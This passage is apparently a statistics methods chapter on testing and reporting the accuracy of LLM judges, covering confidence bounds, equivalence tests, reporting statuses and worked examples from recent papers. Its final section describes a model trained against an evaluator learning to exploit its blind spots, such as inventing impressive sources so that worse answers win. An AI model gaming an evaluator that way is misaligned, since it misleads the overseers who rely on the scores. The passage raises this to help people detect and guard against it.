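These are small models from 2024, so current judges may do better. The table also shows why a ladder needs fine enough steps. Qwen2.5-14B made no mistakes even at the smallest gap, so we can't tell from this test what the smallest difference it can rank is.

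For each judge, Usami and colleagues report the smallest tested gap at which the judge was right at least 75% of the time. This is close to the definition of resolution used here, but it uses observed accuracy instead of a lower bound. There were only ten tasks, and judgements about the same task are related. If each task counts as one trial, a perfect score gives a lower bound of 0.74, so the test was too small to certify any judge at a threshold of 0.75, though it could certify a judge with a perfect score at a threshold of 0.5.

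With one prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose one of two equally good answers in 26% of judgements. A stricter prompt stopped this, but it also made the model call more ties when the answers differed by one requirement, so it chose the better answer only 50% of the time instead of 94%. The model may still have detected the difference and treated it as too small to count, and Usami and colleagues say they can't tell from their data. Requiring the model to choose an answer would avoid this ambiguity.

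### How fine the resolution needs to be

Errors on close pairs often do little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that made more of their errors on pairs that were far apart produced worse overall rankings.

Their results for real judges show a similar pattern. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25, which could easily have arisen by chance.

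An evaluator with coarse resolution can therefore be good enough to sort a large collection of essays, but it would be a poor choice for picking the best of several strong drafts. Brocai and Becker agree that close pairs matter more when people compare leading systems. The tester should decide which differences matter in use and make the smallest of them the last step of the test.

### Differences that the evaluator doesn't perceive

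The difference may become too small for the evaluator to perceive. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes this limit by putting two inputs in the same class if the evaluator can't tell them apart. The evaluator computes its verdict from what it perceives, so it must give the same verdict for every input in a class.

Each test pair can be shown to the evaluator in two orders. If the evaluator can't tell these orders apart, it will choose the same position both times and be right in exactly one of them. When the tester randomises the order, the evaluator's accuracy on such pairs is therefore one half, and testing more pairs only makes the estimate of that accuracy more precise.

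The reverse doesn't hold, because an evaluator may perceive a difference and still prefer the worse output. Mahran also treats perception as all or nothing, while real evaluators usually lose accuracy gradually. A score near one half could come from an evaluator that perceives no difference, or from one that notices the difference in a few pairs and guesses on the rest.

### The resolution of a benchmark

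Researchers also use "resolution" for the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect. That difference depends heavily on the number of questions, so even a perfect evaluator can't reliably separate two similar systems with only ten questions.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measures this for benchmarks with answer keys, where no evaluator judges quality. It divides the number of questions in the benchmark, N, by the number needed to detect the observed gap between two models:

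N* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]²

Here δ is the gap in accuracy, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If N/N* is below 1, the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 20,000 questions, about twice the 10,042 in the benchmark. There were too few questions to detect the gap in 11 of the 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard, and in 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro.

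When a judge supplies the scores, adding questions may not be enough. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used nine judge models to score the outputs of dozens of systems from 0 to 5. The uncertainty in a comparison includes these two terms:

σ²(system × question) / number of questions + σ²(system × judge) / number of judges

The system × judge variance reflects how much judges differ in which systems they favour. It is divided by the number of judges, so adding judges reduces its effect but adding questions does not.

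Across four sets of questions, the smallest detectable difference between systems ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 published improvements that Anand collected was 0.28 points. Even with unlimited questions, a single judge could not have detected differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the set.

These limits apply to scores given to one output at a time. When judges instead compared two systems' outputs in both orders, the system × judge variance almost disappeared, and one judge was enough for a reliable ranking of 11 systems. In single comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first.

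## Reporting evaluators with no demonstrated resolution

An evaluator that fails the graded test at the largest difference has no demonstrated resolution. It may be unable to rank the outputs, it may consistently prefer the worse output, or the tester may have used too few pairs. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs an upper bound on the evaluator's accuracy as well as a lower one.

### Five statuses

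The upper bound, U, is the accuracy at which an evaluator would have a 5% chance of getting x or fewer of n pairs right:

U = Beta⁻¹(0.95; x + 1, n − x)

For a perfect score the upper bound is 1. Before the test, the tester fixes the threshold p0 and a margin m. An accuracy within m of one half counts as practically no better than guessing. The margin depends on the use. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.60 needs about 25 times as many comparisons as a perfect one, so researchers who can't run that many could set m at 0.10.

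The tester then gives the evaluator the first status in this list that applies:

1. Untestable: even a perfect score would not have put the lower bound above p0.
2. Certified: the lower bound is above p0.
3. Inverted: the upper bound is below one half.
4. Within m of chance: the lower bound is above 0.5 − m and the upper bound is below 0.5 + m.
5. Not demonstrated: none of the above.

With a threshold of one half and a margin of 0.10, five example results come out as follows:

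| Correct | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.473 | 1 | Untestable |
| 12 of 20 | 0.394 | 0.783 | Not demonstrated |
| 100 of 200 | 0.440 | 0.560 | Within 0.10 of chance |
| 4 of 20 | 0.071 | 0.401 | Inverted |
| 560 of 1,000 | 0.534 | 0.586 | Certified, but weak |

Four pairs are too few to certify an evaluator, because even a perfect run needs at least five pairs to put the lower confidence bound above one half. Even 40 pairs are too few if they come from only three prompts and the tester counts each prompt as one trial.

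The evaluator with 560 correct out of 1,000 is better than chance, but its accuracy is within 0.10 of chance. The report should include both facts. At an accuracy of 0.56, the evaluator's errors multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 70, so few researchers could use it to compare similar systems.

A stricter scheme avoids this overlap. *Three-sided hypothesis testing* (Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, 2010) proposed testing for superiority, equivalence and inferiority together in clinical trials. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald) explains how researchers in other fields can use the same approach to test whether an effect lies below, within or above a margin. Under this scheme, an evaluator would have to show an accuracy above 0.60 to count as better than chance, and 560 out of 1,000 would count as practically equivalent to guessing. A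 tester who prefers this scheme can set the threshold at 0.60.

If the threshold is above one half, the upper bound can also show that an evaluator falls short of it. With a threshold of 0.75, the evaluator with 560 correct would lack a certificate, and its upper bound of 0.586 would be evidence that its accuracy is too low.

An evaluator that guesses has at most a 5% chance of being falsely certified and at most a further 5% chance of being labelled inverted. Using 97.5% bounds for both statuses keeps the total chance of either error to at most 5%.

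### Why failing a test is not proof of no ability

The evaluator that ranked 12 of 20 pairs correctly may be guessing, because a guesser scores at least 12 in 25% of tests. It may also be fairly good, because an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.75 scores 12 or fewer in 10% of tests, and 0.75 is below the upper bound of 0.783.

Medical researchers have often confused these possibilities. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had 100, which gave it only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

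Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the trials had seemed negative, doctors were slow to appreciate the main drug's value.

Several tests that each fail to certify an evaluator can certify it when combined. Suppose five teams test the same judge on separate sets of 20 pairs, and it gets 12 right each time. Each team should report "not demonstrated". Combined, the judge has 60 correct out of 100, which gives a lower bound of 0.513 and certifies it at a threshold of one half. This works only if the total includes every test of the judge and no team stopped early because of its score. Being able to combine results is a good reason to publish the counts from failed tests.

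### Showing that an evaluator is close to chance

A non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to distinguish the two. This method reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that a meaningful effect exists and testing whether the data contradict that assumption.

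The standard method uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 0.10, one tests whether the accuracy could be 0.60 or higher, and the other tests whether it could be 0.40 or lower. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.60 would get 100 or fewer of 200 pairs right only about 0.3% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.40 would get 100 or more right equally rarely. If an evaluator gets exactly 100 right, the tester can therefore reject both accuracies and conclude that the true accuracy lies between them.

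For 12 out of 20, the same calculations give 58% and 5.7%, so the tester can't reject either hypothesis. Each test can use the full 5% error rate because the evaluator has to pass both. *Equivalence Tests* explains that a researcher who follows this procedure will wrongly dismiss an effect as large as the margin no more often than the chosen error rate.

Showing that an evaluator is close to chance takes many more pairs than certifying a good one. With a margin of 0.10, a test needs about 220 pairs to have an 80% probability of showing that a guessing evaluator is close to chance, and with fewer than about 75 pairs it cannot show this at all. A margin of 0.05 requires about 870 pairs. When a small test fails to certify an evaluator, the only possible result is therefore usually "not demonstrated".

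The tester should choose the margin before seeing the score. Otherwise, a tester who wants to dismiss an evaluator could widen the margin until it covers the result. A wide margin also makes the conclusion less useful, since an evaluator "within 0.30 of chance" could have an accuracy of 0.79.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the score. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists it among the ways to investigate whether there is any effect at all. An evaluator that guesses has a 5.6% probability of scoring exactly 100 out of 200. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, each of the 201 possible scores has a probability of 0.5%, so a score of 100 favours guessing by a factor of about 11. For 12 out of 20, the factor is only 2.5. These factors depend on which accuracies are assumed to be plausible, so the bounds are a better basis for a status.

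### Evaluators that are reliably wrong

A guesser gets four or fewer of 20 pairs right in only 0.6% of tests, so a score this low suggests that the evaluator detects some difference between the outputs but tends to pick the worse one. The tester should first check the set-up for mistakes. The answer key may be reversed, the prompt may ask which output is worse, or the software may read "A" as "B". If the set-up is correct, the evaluator may penalize a feature that good outputs share, such as their length.

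Reversing the evaluator's verdicts would turn four correct out of 20 into 16, with a lower bound of 0.599. The reversed evaluator should then pass a new test on new pairs, because a tester who is willing to use the verdicts in either direction gives a guesser two chances to be certified. The reversal may also fail on other kinds of output, because favoring shorter answers helps only where they tend to be better.

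### What to include in the report

The table shows a complete report for a fictitious judge with 12 correct out of 20:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Judge J, version of 3 September 2026, prompt 4, temperature 0 |
| Source of pairs | 20 news summaries written for this test, each paired with a copy containing planted errors |
| Differences tested | Eight planted errors |
| Score | 12 correct out of 20, none undecided |
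| Bounds and method | 0.394 and 0.783, exact, each one-sided at 95% |
| Threshold and margin | 0.50 and 0.10, fixed before the test |
| Power | 80% at a true accuracy of 0.80, 42% at 0.70 |
| Status | Not demonstrated |

If the evaluator left pairs undecided, the report should include the number of undecided pairs and explain how the tester counted them. It should also include the number of other evaluators or prompts the tester tried.

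The tester should calculate power at an accuracy that seemed plausible before the test. Using the observed accuracy of 0.60 would give a power of 13%, but this adds no information because a low observed accuracy always gives low power.

In running text, one sentence can give the status and the most important numbers:

| Status | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Certified | Judge J ordered 560 of 1,000 pairs correctly (95% lower bound 0.534), which certifies it at a threshold of 0.50, but its accuracy is probably below 0.59. |
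| Not demonstrated | Judge J ordered 12 of 20 pairs correctly (95% bounds 0.394 and 0.783), which does not demonstrate that it can rank such pairs; a judge with an accuracy of 0.70 would fail this test 58% of the time. |
| Within a margin of chance | Judge J ordered 100 of 200 pairs correctly (95% bounds 0.440 and 0.560), so its accuracy on such pairs is within 0.10 of chance. |
| Inverted | Judge J ordered 4 of 20 pairs correctly (95% upper bound 0.401), so it prefers the worse output in most such pairs. |
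| Untestable | Only four pairs were available, so no score could have shown whether Judge J can rank such pairs. |

Researchers use various terms for an inconclusive result. Pu and colleagues use "unsupported" for samples too small for even a perfect result to pass. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, uses "unresolved" in a study of scores meant to identify the important steps in an AI agent's work. One score had a median correlation of only 0.019 with the steps' measured importance, but Zhang notes that this does not show that the score contains no information. "Not demonstrated" is slightly better because it describes the test rather than the evaluator, but any of these terms is adequate if the confidence bounds appear next to it.

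### Why a blank, a zero or "50%" is misleading

If a table leaves an evaluator's result blank, readers can't tell whether the evaluator failed, the test was too small or nobody ran it. They also can't tell how many evaluators failed, which makes the certified ones look more impressive than they are.

Entering a zero is worse, because an accuracy of zero would mean that the evaluator was wrong every time, and a resolution of zero would mean that it could rank outputs with no difference between them, which no evaluator could do. Zhang correctly avoids recording a zero in a similar case, where a method gives every step the same score and its correlation with anything else is therefore undefined.

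The test doesn't support reporting an evaluator's accuracy as 50%. The evaluator in the example scored 60%, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Only an equivalence test can show that an evaluator's accuracy is close to 50%. Using 50% for both accuracies would also make the formula that corrects win rates for the evaluator's errors divide by zero.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, show how much information is lost when uncertain results count as failures. A judge model examined records of two AI agents working on 300 web tasks, and could answer that the record supported success, supported failure or left the matter unresolved:

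| Agent | Supported success | Supported failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.0% | 74.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 62.5% | 23.2% |

The agents look almost equal if success and failure are the only categories. The third column shows that the judge could not settle nearly a quarter of Claude's tasks, so Claude's true success rate might be much higher than Qwen's. A table of evaluators that merges "not demonstrated" with "close to chance" hides the same kind of difference.

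### How recent papers report doubtful judges

In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) reports that the study's judge, GPT-5, did not reach the level of agreement with a human rater that had been required in advance. The study compared four ways of organising a collection of 709 pages, and GPT-5 graded 960 answers that Claude Opus 4.8 had written using these four versions. Before the main runs, Cochran registered a plan that required a kappa of at least 0.60 between GPT-5 and the human rater, but the kappa was 0.23 on a sample of 144 answers.

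Cochran mentions the judge's shortfall in the abstract, gives both numbers, and calls it a "material limitation". Under the plan, a low kappa should also have led to a revised rubric and a new round of grading. Cochran did not do this, and lists the omission as a deviation from the plan.

The explanation for the low kappa is partly convincing. GPT-5 and the rater gave the same mark for correctness in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.30. This can happen when nearly all answers get top marks. If two graders each give the top mark to a random 90% of answers and a lower mark to the rest, they agree 82% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better. Kappa was even lower for citations (0.10) and padding (0.13), where the graders often disagreed.

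Those two criteria matter for the main conclusion, that answers from the reorganised collection were about as good as before. The new version lost 0.17 points on correctness and completeness combined, and the overall score stayed level only because it gained 0.19 on citations and padding, where the judge and the rater agreed least. The rater's marks also showed no overall loss, which supports the conclusion, but the rater was Cochran, and the sample was small.

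Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use verdicts much like the five statuses. They compare language-model judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. Two judges are "separated" if the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy excludes zero, and at "parity" if the 90% interval lies within five percentage points of zero. Otherwise the comparison is "inconclusive".

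For a decision model called Jev, 8 of 27 comparisons were separated, 8 were at parity and 11 were inconclusive. A report that used only "significant" and "not significant" would have grouped the parity and inconclusive comparisons together. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the five-point margin after seeing the results, but they disclose this and give the smallest margin that each comparison would support. In comparisons for another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, one pair was both separated and at parity, like the evaluator that is certified but weak.

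The main claim, that decision models can often stand in for language-model judges, relies on comparisons in which the decision model was not significantly worse. The stronger evidence for Jev is the 12 of 27 comparisons in which it won (four) or was at parity (eight). The 11 inconclusive comparisons don't show that Jev is as good as the language-model judges.

These verdicts also compare judges only with each other, not with chance or a simple rule. On ratings of chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, Jev matched the human rating 48.6% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8%, a difference too small to show which is better. Giving every reply the same rating would have matched the human rating 60.0% of the time.

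In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ranked 45 models using verdicts from a panel of judges. They used a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies each difference in quality by the judge's estimated discrimination, γ, so a judge with a γ of zero is guessing. One judge, GLM-4.5-Air, had an estimated γ of about zero, and Xu and colleagues excluded it from the final calculation.

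The researchers excluded the judge because its γ made the confidence intervals numerically unstable, not because it had failed a test of ability. In another experiment they kept a judge with a γ of 0.046, whose verdicts then had almost no influence. The reason for an exclusion belongs in the report, since readers would otherwise assume that the researchers had shown the judge to be useless. A γ near zero could also result from the set-up. All the judges had to answer without explanation within 1,024 tokens, which may not suit models that reason at length before answering. Because the statistical model allows only positive values of γ, a judge that consistently preferred the worse output would also end up near zero.

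### Rankings that the evaluator has already produced

Researchers often use an evaluator to rank their outputs before discovering that it has no certificate. They can then withhold the ranking, show the outputs unranked, or publish the ranking and label it exploratory.

Researchers might withhold the results because readers remember an order and forget the warning attached to it. A judge that guesses will still put one of ten systems first, and that system's developers may quote the result without the caveat. But if the results are withheld, nobody else can check or reuse the verdicts. If researchers withhold only the rankings they dislike, the published ones will be a biased selection.

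When the outputs themselves are useful, such as a shortlist of research ideas for people to read, researchers can present them unranked. They can list the outputs alphabetically and put the individual verdicts in a data file. Printing the evaluator's scores beside the outputs would lead readers to rank them anyway.

An exploratory ranking makes sense when the next step is a better test. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.70 fails the 20-pair test more often than not, so an uncertified ranking may still contain useful information, especially if it averages many verdicts. The label should appear in the table's title so that people are less likely to lose it when they copy the results.

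Whether to report a ranking should depend on the evaluator's status. Rankings from an inverted evaluator are probably misleading and should stay out of the report until the tester has found the cause. If an evaluator is within a small margin of chance, its ranking carries little information, and an unordered list is enough. If the test did not demonstrate the evaluator's ability, or could not have done so, an exploratory ranking is reasonable when the stakes are low. A longer test is often better still, because acting on a wrong ranking may cause more trouble than testing 40 or 50 new pairs.

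*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) omits from its main comparison two judge models that were near chance at choosing between responses, but reports them in an appendix. This keeps the failures on record without distracting from the useful judges.

### Whether to weight weak evaluators instead

Discarding weak evaluators wastes information, because several weak but independent evaluators can be accurate when combined. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend weighting evaluators instead of excluding the weak ones. With ten evaluators on data from Chatbot Arena, their weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 under equal weights. In another test, with six weak evaluators and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. That result is less persuasive, because the reference ranking came from the same weighting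 method applied to more data.

But the right weights depend on the accuracies, which are exactly what the tester doesn't know. If judges make independent errors, the best weighted vote gives each verdict a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The evaluator that got 12 out of 20 correct has an observed accuracy of 0.60, which gives a weight of 0.41. The lower bound gives a weight of −0.43 and the upper bound gives 1.28, so the tester can't be sure whether to count the evaluator's verdicts for or against the outputs it prefers.

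Xu and colleagues estimate the weights from the verdicts themselves, so they don't need a key. A judge gets a high weight if its verdicts fit the overall ranking. They warn that this weight does not measure objective correctness. If most of the judges favour longer answers, the method will give the most weight to the judges that do so most consistently. Their model also assumes that judges' errors are independent, but the studies cited earlier found that they are correlated.

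Weighting is therefore a good option when the tester has enough test pairs to estimate every judge's accuracy, or can check the combined ranking against people's choices. The tester can also certify the whole weighted panel as one evaluator on new pairs, without certifying each member. The certificate then covers the panel with those fixed weights.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate stops being valid when the evaluator changes, such as when the model is updated, or when its settings or the kind of pair change. Rao and Callison-Burch used undated model names for their language-model judges, which can hide an update. The report should therefore give a dated version if one exists, and otherwise the dates of the test.

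If the old version is still available, the tester can sometimes extend the certificate without a new key. The two versions' accuracies can't differ by more than the share of pairs on which they disagree. Suppose the old version ranked 80 of 100 pairs correctly, which gives a lower bound of 0.72 on its accuracy, and the two versions disagree on 4 of 200 new pairs of the same kind. The upper bound on their disagreement rate is then about 0.045, so the new version's accuracy is at least about 0.68. Each bound has a 5% error rate, so this conclusion holds with 90% confidence. A tester who wants 95% should use two 97.5% bounds.

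A certificate also doesn't carry over to a new kind of output. When Li and colleagues compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, Jev's accuracy was within about two percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's on chat quality and safety, but 7 to 28 points lower on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. A tester who had certified Jev on chat responses would have learned little about its ability to judge code.

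Li and colleagues also show that a small local test can be enough. They used Jev's decision when its confidence was above a cut-off and passed the remaining cases to GPT-6. Choosing the cut-off from the observed accuracy on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower confidence bound on the same number of examples reduced the risk to about 5%, and setting a separate cut-off for each kind of task reduced it to below 1%.

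The hardest change to notice comes from optimisation. When developers train a model on an evaluator's verdicts, or keep the output it ranks highest out of many, they favour outputs that exploit its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 20% of pairs in which the worse answer cites impressive but invented sources. If such pairs make up 5% of the test, the evaluator's accuracy is 91%. If training leads the model to invent sources until such pairs make up 60%, accuracy falls to 50%, although the evaluator has not changed.

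Some of the evidence from Jev supports the same conclusion. When the wrong answer in a pair was written more elaborately, Jev's accuracy was 13.5 points lower than GPT-6's. Those answers came from a benchmark, not from training against Jev, but such training could easily reward elaborate writing.

Developers who optimise against an evaluator should draw new test pairs from the model's current outputs at planned intervals, and have people or a reliable checker decide which output in each pair is better. If the evaluator no longer passes certification on these pairs, they should stop training on its verdicts until they have a certified replacement.
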